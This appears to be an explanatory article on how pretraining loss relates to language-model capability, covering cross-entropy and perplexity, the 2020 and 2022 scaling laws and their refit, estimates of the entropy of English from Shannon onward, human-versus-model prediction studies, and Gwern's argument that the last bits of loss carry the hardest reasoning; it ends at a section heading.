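# How falling pretraining loss translates into useful capabilities

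## What pretraining loss measures and how it falls with scale

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building one, developers run the network over a vast corpus of web pages, books and code. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the actual next piece a higher probability. The loss measures how poorly the network predicts the text, so lower is better. It falls in a very regular way as developers add parameters, training text and computing power ("compute").

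Loss also falls slowly. Under the best-known early formula, ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of a series of OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the series as 13 models scored on one fixed set of held-out code. In that series, loss fell by a similarly modest amount from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from about 0.99 to about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose only from 37% to 40%, but users found GPT-4 much more capable.

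A model may gain new skills even when its average prediction error falls by only a few percent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) raised this possibility in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that established the trend in loss. They wrote that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared this to economic growth, a smooth total that does not show the particular inventions behind it. They did not test whether such changes occur.

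### From token probabilities to a loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in the 2020 experiments). At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The loss uses only one of those numbers, the probability *p* of the token that actually came next. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

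Pretraining loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers compute it on text held out from training. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 1/2, and 6.9 if it was 1/1,000. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

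Take the sentence "She poured the tea slowly", and suppose that a model sees "She" and then predicts each of the other four words in turn, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Cost in nats (−ln *p*) | Cost in bits (−log₂ *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| poured | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| tea | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| slowly | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| Whole continuation | 0.00001 | 11.51 | 16.61 |

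Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss here is 11.51 / 4 = 2.88 nats per token, or 4.15 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. Here it is e^2.88 ≈ 17.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens. OpenAI plots "log-perplexity", which is the same as cross-entropy, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

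Now suppose a better model doubles the probability of "tea" to 0.2 and changes nothing else. The loss drops by 0.17 nats, or 6%. Small improvements on all four words could have produced the same drop, which is one reason it is hard to infer a model's skills from its loss curve.

Using the model's predictions, a standard coding method can store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. Those four words with their spaces come to 22 characters, which take 176 bits at the usual eight bits each but only about 17 with the model's help. For this reason, Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

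Dividing the 16.61 bits by the 22 characters gives 0.75 bits per character. This is a safer unit for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another model's tokenizer splits "slowly" into "slow" and "ly", and the whole continuation still has a probability of one in 100,000. The continuation is now five tokens instead of four, so the loss per token falls from 2.88 to 2.30 and perplexity falls from 17.8 to 10, even though the predictions are no better. Bits per character stay at 0.75. In the 2020 data, a token averaged 4.3 characters, so a loss of 2 nats per token was about 0.67 bits per character.

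*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Loss also depends on the corpus. Code is more repetitive than prose, so a loss of 0.9 on OpenAI's code does not show how the same model would score on web text.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Whenever one resource was scarce and the others plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the scarce one:

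| Scarce resource | Loss in nats per token | Constant | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters *N* | (N_c / N)^0.076 | N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ | −5% |
| Training tokens *D* | (D_c / D)^0.095 | D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³ | −6% |
| Compute *C*, well allocated | (C_c / C)^0.050 | C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days | −3% |

*N* excludes the embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns tokens into vectors. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning, while the exponents determine how fast loss falls with scale. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide had little effect on the loss. As loss on the training distribution fell, loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, stayed a roughly constant amount above it.

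These exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the fact that it held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could train cheap models, fit a line to their losses and predict the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

The formulas set no lower limit on loss, so taken literally they predict that it falls to zero. That cannot happen, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will pick. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must level off. They also found that their equations eventually contradict each other. At around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law starts to predict a lower loss than the data law allows.

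### A formula with a floor

Two years later a group at DeepMind put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion, and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The constant *E* is the irreducible loss, the floor that a perfect predictor would reach; its true value for natural text is hard to pin down. The next term is the penalty for having only *N* parameters, and the last is the penalty for having trained on only *D* tokens. Together those two terms make up the reducible loss. The split rests on an identity from information theory: a model's expected cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text itself plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the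 true ones. Only that distance can shrink.

The paper's practical purpose was to decide how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model trains on less text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and a dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out embedding parameters and working with small models. It simulated the Hoffmann study under those conditions and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

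DeepMind tested its answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as its older model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher across a large range of benchmarks.

The published constants were flawed, however. They implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the paper's other two methods supported 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula. The floor *E* rose to 1.8172, *A* to 482.01 and α to 0.3478, while *B* and β rose more sharply, to 2,085.43 and 0.3658.

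Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The first was rounding β, the power to which the formula raises the number of training tokens, from 0.2849 to 0.28. With 10¹¹ tokens, this inflates the data term by about 13%. The second was that the original fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The early stop also explained some oddly narrow error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that justifying such narrow bars would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla, but some of its estimates are still imprecise. The standard error on *B*, for example, is 1,293, more than half the estimate.

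### A hundredfold more compute, worked through

The refitted formula lets us compare Chinchilla with a model trained on one hundredth of its compute, also at 20 tokens per parameter. Losses are in nats per token, and each is rounded separately.

| | Smaller model | Chinchilla's size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion | ×10 |
| Training tokens | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | ×10 |
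| Compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 5.9 × 10²³ | ×100 |
| Floor *E* | 1.817 | 1.817 | none |
| Parameter term | 0.182 | 0.081 | −55% |
| Data term | 0.175 | 0.075 | −57% |
| Reducible loss | 0.356 | 0.157 | −56% |
| Total loss | 2.173 | 1.974 | −9% |

The effect of the same hundredfold increase looks small or substantial depending on the row. Total loss falls by 9%, and perplexity falls from 8.8 to 7.2. But more than four fifths of the smaller model's loss is irreducible, and the increase removes over half of the rest.

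Kaplan and colleagues had already made this point with a thought experiment. If we appended random tokens to every text, each model's loss would rise by the same fixed amount, although no model would have become worse at language. They argued that the loss's distance from its floor would then be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in that distance might greatly improve quality. The claim about quality is a conjecture that the arithmetic cannot confirm or rule out.

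A gap in loss small enough to look like noise on a chart can accompany a clear difference in test scores, as it does with Gopher and Chinchilla. For models of their sizes, the refitted formula gives losses of 2.00 and 1.97, a gap of 1.3% in total loss and 14% in reducible loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single pair of models trained on slightly different mixtures of text, and the losses are calculated from a formula.

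The split between the floor and the reducible loss is less certain than the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' own unrounded constants give the two models losses of 2.154 and 1.921, within about 0.05 of the refit. But those constants also give a lower floor, so the larger model's reducible loss is 0.227 instead of 0.157, about 45% higher.

### How far researchers rely on these fits in 2026

The 2022 result has held up as a guide to dividing a budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found its guidance robust. Textbook treatments such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teach the formula and the ratio of 20, but warn that the ratio minimises training loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now train small models on far more text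 than the ratio calls for, because a small model with a low loss is cheap to serve.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula fits existing runs well but predicts larger ones poorly, with errors that grow with the jump in compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised law that cuts the error to about a third of the old formula's when extrapolating to larger models on one large collection of runs, though it does little better on the farthest extrapolations there. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) proposes replacing the two-variable formula with a small neural network that learns the loss surface. It also warns that leaving out the loss floor, as the 2020 fits did, makes the exponents far too small. The refit supports this, since reducible loss along its best allocation falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.18, compared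 with the 2020 exponent of 0.050 for the whole loss.

The floor, *E*, is the least trustworthy number. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to several corpora and got values of *E* from 0.41 to 2.40. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the corpora, since some texts are more predictable than others. But even on a single corpus, the web text collection C4, the estimate was 0.41 or 1.13 depending on which combinations of model size and data the experimenters trained. Reducible loss is measured from the floor, so a claim such as "this model has removed 90% of the reducible loss" is uncertain too.

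A fitted law also describes one training recipe, and recipes change. Cotra and colleagues calculate that log-perplexity on OpenAI's code set fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. They plot log-perplexity against date, so the curve combines the effects of larger budgets with those of better methods and data, and nobody outside the company can extract a scaling exponent from it. Raschka asks for the same chart plotted against training compute.

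### Base models and post-trained models

All of these losses are for base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. The products that people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the base model further on worked examples and by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training the model first to predict the next token in public and licensed text, then with RL from human feedback.

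Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. He says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Raschka divides the roles differently, saying that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. On either account, a released product's benchmark scores reflect post-training as well as pretraining.

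Steady returns to pretraining matter for forecasts of powerful AI because a scaling law predicts loss from a planned compute budget, and a reliable link between loss and skill would let forecasters predict ability too. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed base-model perplexity has risen about half as fast as the best models' capability. On that estimate, roughly the other half of the improvement came with lower loss, which makes the link important to forecasts.

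## Measuring the entropy floor of text

Loss has a floor because writers can continue the same text in different ways, and we could calculate that floor if we knew the probability of each continuation. Suppose that half of all writers who reached a certain point would continue with one word, and a quarter with each of two others. The best possible predictor gives those words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its loss is 1 bit half of the time and 2 bits the other half. The average, 1.5 bits, is the lowest achievable and is called the entropy of the next word.

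The entropy rate applies the same idea to a whole source of text, such as English novels. Write *F_N* for the average entropy of a character given the *N* − 1 characters before it. The entropy rate *h* is the value that *F_N* approaches as the context grows without limit:

$$F_N = H(X_N \mid X_1,\dots,X_{N-1}), \qquad h=\lim_{N\to\infty}F_N$$

*Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (Han, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) describes this rate as the fundamental limit on the expected loss of any predictor that uses all the earlier symbols to predict the next one. A longer context cannot raise *F_N*, because a predictor can ignore the extra characters. An entropy measured with a finite context is therefore an upper bound on *h*, and so is the average loss of any real predictor.

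### The guessing game of 1951

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon first used frequency tables to estimate the entropy of English. He reduced English to 27 symbols, the letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each symbol is lowers this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous symbol to 3.32, and knowing the previous two to about 3.1. He had no tables for longer sequences, so he relied on a person's implicit knowledge of the statistics of English.

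The experiment went like this:

1. He picked 100 passages of 15 characters at random from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone.
2. The subject guessed the first character of a passage, with frequency tables and a dictionary to hand, and kept guessing until she was right. He recorded the number of guesses.
3. She then guessed the next character, knowing all the ones before it, and so on to the end of the passage.
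4. In a further test she guessed characters after seeing about 100 earlier ones.

Her first guess was right 80 times out of 100 with the long context. Without context, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time.

The guess counts hold all the information in the text. If we had the counts and an exact copy of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, we could recover every letter: a count of 3 means the copy's third guess. So the text cannot have more entropy than the sequence of counts. Let *q_i* be the share of characters that took *i* guesses. Shannon proved that, for an ideal guesser,

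$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F_N \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

In an invented example, the subject needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%. The right-hand side is the ordinary entropy of those shares, 1.02 bits. It ignores what the context reveals about how hard each character is to guess, so the true entropy can only be the same or lower. The left-hand side is the entropy of the most predictable text that could have produced the same shares. In that text, the next character is certain at 70% of positions, equally likely to be either of two characters at 10%, and equally likely to be any of four at 20%, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 bits.

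Shannon's real counts with about 100 characters of context gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. People often cite these figures as the range for the entropy of English, but the lower bound may not hold. Its proof assumes an ideal guesser, and a fallible one takes more guesses, which can raise the computed lower bound. Shannon thought, from rough calculations, that the slack in the formula more than made up for this. Both bounds apply to *F*₁₀₀, and the limit *h* could be lower than either. Sampling error was also large. His upper bound rose from 1.7 bits at the fourteenth character to 2.1 at the fifteenth, although the true value cannot rise with more context.

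Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, had computer models play the Shannon game to estimate where the true entropy lies between the lower and upper bounds. A model's actual entropy is known, so he could compare it with the bounds implied by its guesses. For the largest text in one test (731,000 characters), the model's actual entropy was 63% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. Mahoney used such simulations to estimate the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less.

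### Bets and larger samples

Counting guesses shows which letter a person preferred but not how strongly, so in 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to gamble instead. Suppose a bettor spreads all their capital over the 27 symbols, and the symbol that comes next pays 27 times the stake on it. If they staked a fraction *p* of their capital on that symbol, their capital is multiplied by 27*p*. Over many characters, capital grows at log₂ 27 (about 4.76) bits per character minus the bettor's loss, so the loss can be calculated from the final balance. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Cover and King's 12 subjects ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character on passages from the Jefferson biography. Two subjects got 1.26 and 1.30 on another book.

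Ren and colleagues also note that the 1951 experiment had a single subject, reportedly the experimenter's wife. They tried the gambling method online but went back to guessing because most participants gave up. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. First-guess accuracy kept improving up to 100 characters of context, where it reached nearly 80%. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, at 70 characters. Their main estimate of 1.22 bits comes from extending a curve to infinite context, and nobody knows the curve's correct shape. They also found that an estimate may need around 1,000 predictions at each context length to settle, compared with the 100 used in 1951, and that smaller samples tend to give values that are too low.

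### Estimates from language models

A language model's loss is already an upper bound on the entropy of text, so estimating entropy this way doesn't require people to guess or bet. The model can also use far more context than a volunteer will read. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured how loss depends on context length. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a single entropy rate for a type of text. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) counted repetitions in finished texts.

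| Work | Text | Context | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheibner and colleagues | Web pages (C4), Wikipedia, news, stories and poetry | Up to about 10,000 characters | Average loss of four models (1 to 8 billion parameters) at each context length | Still falling at the longest contexts for web pages and Wikipedia; no single value |
| Zhong and colleagues | 925 stories posted on Reddit | Whole stories of about 100 to 2,500 tokens | Slope of Llama-3.3-70B's total loss against story length | 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character |
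| Tanaka-Ishii | Project Gutenberg books and GPT-written stories, in sets of 100 | Whole texts averaging about 35,000 to 600,000 characters | Growth of entropy with the length of repeated character sequences | Growth exponents; no entropy rate |

The figure of 1 bit per character is imprecise. Zhong and colleagues assume three to four characters per token, so 2.56 nats per token converts to between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.03 characters per token for narrative text with the tokenizer of a related Llama model, which would put the stories at about 0.92 bits per character. Fitting a straight line also assumes that each extra token adds the same loss on average, so the method cannot detect whether the loss per token falls as a story goes on.

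Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain their measured value of 2.56 nats per token. They had a language model split each story into a few coherent parts, then keep splitting those parts down to single tokens. A simple random model of such trees, with up to four branches at each split, has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. Texts with higher losses fit trees with more branches, with children's stories at the low end and poems at the high end. This suggests that the way a text organises its meaning accounts for much of its unpredictability. But the tree model leaves out word choice, grammar and facts about the world, and a language model produced the trees, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

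### Why the floor keeps moving

Text becomes easier to predict as it goes on because the reader has more context. A reader 10,000 characters into a biography knows its subject, the names of the subject's relatives and the author's favourite phrases. Scheibner and colleagues found that a growing fraction of tokens became almost certain and that the uncertainty of the rest slowly shrank, with both changes contributing about equally to the effect.

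Three of their four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which is some evidence that the decline is a property of the text rather than of any one model. They also checked the text without a model, by measuring how much knowing one character helps predict another at a given distance. In the web text, faint correlations persisted across thousands of characters. When they trained a small model of their own, its loss at short contexts levelled off quickly while its loss at long contexts kept falling. Some of the loss that looks irreducible in a weak model therefore comes from long-range structure it has not yet learned.

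It is still unclear how far entropy falls as context grows. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued from the 1951 data that it falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of characters of context. On that rule, 1 bit per character at 100 characters would become 0.1 at 10,000 and keep falling toward zero. Scheibner and colleagues measured a much slower decline than the short-context data would suggest, but on web text they saw no sign of it stopping. On poetry the loss did seem to level off, at a much higher value. They could not tell whether the difference between genres comes from the writing or from how much similar text was in the models' training data.

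Tanaka-Ishii shows why counting within finite texts does not settle the entropy rate, *h*. The entropy of a block of *m* characters is *hm* + *G*(*m*), where *G* grows more slowly than *m*. If *h* is zero, only *G* is left. Over the lengths of real books, the two terms are too hard to separate, so the study fitted the growth without estimating *h*. It describes whether *h* is above zero as unsettled.

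The entropy floor for a model depends on how much context it can use. A model limited to the previous 1,000 characters cannot achieve an average loss below the entropy at that context length. A longer window lowers the limit, even though the text is the same.

### The fitted constant and the human score

The fitted constant *E* in a scaling law and the loss of a human reader are both easy to mistake for the entropy of text.

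A model's measured loss is an upper bound on the entropy, apart from sampling error, but *E* is an extrapolation and is not a bound. It will be too high if the models in the fit share a limitation that scaling does not fix, such as a short context window, and too low if loss flattens out sooner than the fitted curve does. *E* also depends on the form of the equation, the corpus and the tokenizer, so a value from one fit does not apply to another.

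At 4.3 characters per token, DeepMind's 2022 estimate of 1.69 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character, and the corrected value of 1.82 is about 0.61. Both are close to the 1951 lower bound of 0.6, but only by coincidence, since the newer figures are for a web-scale corpus with capitals and punctuation, while the 1951 bound came from one woman's guesses at a biography in a 27-symbol alphabet.

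Human performance isn't a floor either, because the 1.2 to 1.3 bits from the best-known experiments with people are upper bounds that a better predictor could beat.

### People and models at the same task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people directly with language models. Sixty people read random web text, guessing each token before seeing it. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who each guessed more than 500 tokens, over about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may have held people back, since the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

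Accuracy ignores how confident a guess was. If two predictors both favour the right word, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, they are equally accurate but have very different losses. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly notes that a person playing the 1951 game tries to name the right letter, whereas a language model has to estimate probabilities.

Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran a second game to estimate human loss. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities, but they can say how much likelier one token is than another, and enough of these ratios determine a probability. If the only alternatives to the right token are one twice as likely and one equally likely, the right token has a probability of 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 1/4. Players compared the true next token with one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, without knowing which was which.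 Their estimated loss was higher than the model's. This result is weaker than the one on accuracy because it covers only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and the method penalises people who are bad at stating exact probabilities.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' lead over people in predicting text to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace will predict "Tupelo" where many readers could not. Models also keep an almost perfect record of the text in front of them, so they give repeated passages probabilities near 1, while people forget the wording. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) reports a small test in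 which 13 people tried to predict clauses of stories, with six or seven people trying each clause. For 8 of the 31 clauses, ChatGPT was right in one attempt and none of the people were. Memorised text may explain that lead as well.

Better prediction has even made models less like people. Oh and Linzen report that until about 2022, models with lower loss were better at predicting how long readers spend on each word, but among stronger models, those with lower loss were worse at it. In cloze tests, where people fill in a missing word, *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that several older models gave people's answers probabilities far below the share of people who chose them. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that among the Pythia models, a family trained for research, the one with 2.8 billion parameters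 matched human answers best.

A model can predict text better than people without matching their other abilities. GPT-2 predicted better than the players but wrote less coherently than they could. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh every plausible one, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model that outscores people may still plan badly, and that its higher score may come from wider knowledge.

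### How much loss is left

These measurements give a rough limit on how much further the loss can fall. The refitted DeepMind formula gives a model of Chinchilla's size a loss of 1.97 nats per token, or about 0.66 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token, and better prediction of that text can remove at most that much. If the floor is the refitted 0.61 bits per character, only 8% of the loss can be removed. If the floor is 0.3, more than half can be, and if Hilberg was right about the limit, a model with a long enough context could in principle remove nearly all of it.

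A better estimate of the floor would narrow that range, but it would not show which skills a model needs to reach the floor. The same drop in loss can come from better predictions of little-known astronomers' surnames or of the answers to long calculations. Showing that the remaining loss mostly reflects reasoning would require evidence about which tokens it falls on.

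## The argument that the last bits of loss carry the hardest reasoning

Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a good model's remaining loss comes largely from failures of reasoning. Gwern had no measurements of which tokens accounted for this loss, and based the argument on the order in which models seem to learn things and on how little each later one reduces the loss.

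### The pretraining thesis

Gwern calls this argument the pretraining thesis. Its premises are roughly these:

1. People's writing depends on logic, causes and facts about the world, so a model that predicts it perfectly must capture all of these.
2. A model learns the regularities that save the most bits first: spelling, then which words go together, then grammar, then sense.
3. Each stage saves fewer bits than the one before and takes more training.
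4. Once the model has learned the easy regularities, only understanding can fix the errors that remain.
5. A model whose loss keeps falling must therefore learn to reason, and the last small reductions require the most intelligence.

Gwern gives rough losses for the stages, based on watching small networks that predict one character at a time. He offers these numbers only as illustrations.

| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
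|---|---|
| Nothing (all 256 byte values equally likely) | 8 |
| How common letters and spaces are | about 5 |
| Spelling, punctuation and plurals | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Enough grammar that sentences start to make sense | about 2 |
| Consistent pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences sound human | 1–2 |
| Human performance, on Gwern's estimate | 0.7 |

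Gwern summarizes the argument as "The last bits are deepest." The remaining errors he describes include a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, and ice cream that melts in a freezer.

An analogy with human lives shows why such small reductions in loss might matter. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and these actions fill most of a day. People differ in their rare decisions, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. A small average improvement matters a lot if it comes from making those choices better.

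The thesis also needs to explain why a model would learn to reason when it could memorise. Gwern argues that memorising stops being worthwhile as the data grows. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add, and far more pairs of longer numbers. A small model trained on little text can lower its loss by storing the sums it has seen. Much of the internet contains too many different sums for a model to store, so a general method of addition becomes the more compact way to predict them. This argument works best for skills that a short procedure covers, and it gives no reason to expect the same switch for birthplaces or surnames, which don't follow from a procedure.

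### What a wrong pronoun costs

Gwern's main example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Suppose a model predicts a pronoun after "because" but can't match it to the name, so it gives "he" and "she" a probability of 1/2 each. Its loss on the right word is then −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, while a model that is certain of "she" has a loss of zero on that word. The sentence has 73 characters, so understanding the pronoun lowers the loss by 1/73, or 0.014 bits per character, which Gwern rounds to "<0.02".

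Even that figure overstates how much the error adds to the average loss, because most sentences contain no such choice. The table uses invented frequencies to spread the same 1 bit over longer stretches of text, and compares the results with the loss of about 0.66 bits per character that the refitted DeepMind formula gives for a model of Chinchilla's size.

| One such choice in every | Cost of guessing (bits per character) | Share of a 0.66-bit loss |
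|---|---|---|
| 73 characters | 0.014 | 2% |
| 1,000 characters | 0.001 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 characters | 0.0001 | 0.015% |
| 100,000 characters | 0.00001 | 0.0015% |

If the choice of pronoun comes up once in 10,000 characters, which is several pages, a model that went from guessing to always choosing correctly would lower its loss by only 0.0001 bits per character. By the same formula, the hundredfold increase in compute that leads to Chinchilla lowers loss by about 0.067 bits per character, more than 600 times as much. The pronoun improvement would be too small to see on a loss curve, even though a reader would notice it immediately.

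The low cost comes from rarity. A single confident error can still cost several bits.

Gwern supports the thesis with a passage from Collobert and colleagues' *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011). They noted that only about 0.2 bits per character separated human subjects from simple models that count short sequences of characters, and asked whether a network could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from so small a difference. But they raised the question as an objection to training on cross-entropy. They argued that frequent phrases largely determine its value, while rare but correct phrases matter just as much for learning syntax. They also worried that measuring such small differences reliably would take too much text. So they trained their network to score a real 11-word passage higher than the same passage with its middle word replaced. The later success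 of models trained on cross-entropy shows they were too pessimistic about it as a training signal. Their point about measurement still applies, since a rare skill barely affects average loss.

### Three claims in one slogan

"The last bits are deepest" can mean three different things:

1. Reasoning errors add few bits to the average loss.
2. Models learn to reason last, after they have learned nearly everything else.
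3. Most of the reducible loss that remains in a good model comes from reasoning errors.

The pronoun example supports only the claim that reasoning errors add almost nothing to the average loss. The same is true of many other errors, such as those about the street plan of a small town or a columnist's favourite adjective, because these things rarely come up.

Suppose that a model has 0.050 bits per character of reducible loss, of which 0.030 comes from rare facts and names, 0.015 from authors' habits of style and 0.005 from reasoning. A better model then halves all three amounts. Reasoning errors were always a small part of the loss, at less than 1% of 0.66 bits per character. But the model did not learn to reason last, because its reasoning improved at the same rate as its knowledge, and reasoning was only a tenth of what remained to be learned. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent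 with the pretraining thesis.

Each error adds very little to the loss, which makes it harder to show that reasoning dominates the loss that remains. The refitted formula leaves a model of Chinchilla's size with about 0.05 bits per character of reducible loss. If learning a typical reasoning skill lowers the loss by 0.0001 bits per character, it would take about 500 separate skills to account for all of it. There may well be that many, but the thesis includes no count of them.

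Gwern stated the claim about order most directly two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). Gwern wrote that a GPT model memorises an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss a lot while reasoning only occasionally helps to predict the next token. This compares facts and reasoning as groups, but individual facts are often rarer than individual reasoning skills. For example, the rule that links a name to a pronoun applies to thousands of people, while a birthplace applies to one. If models learn in order of how often they can use something, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, they should learn a widely useful rule before most rare facts.

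There may also always be more facts for a model to learn. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) explains scaling laws by the structure of natural data, which always contains still rarer features. If this is right, loss can keep falling smoothly whether the next features are steps in a proof or the names of minor officials, so falling loss is not evidence that the model has moved on to reasoning.

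### Gwern's doubts and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3

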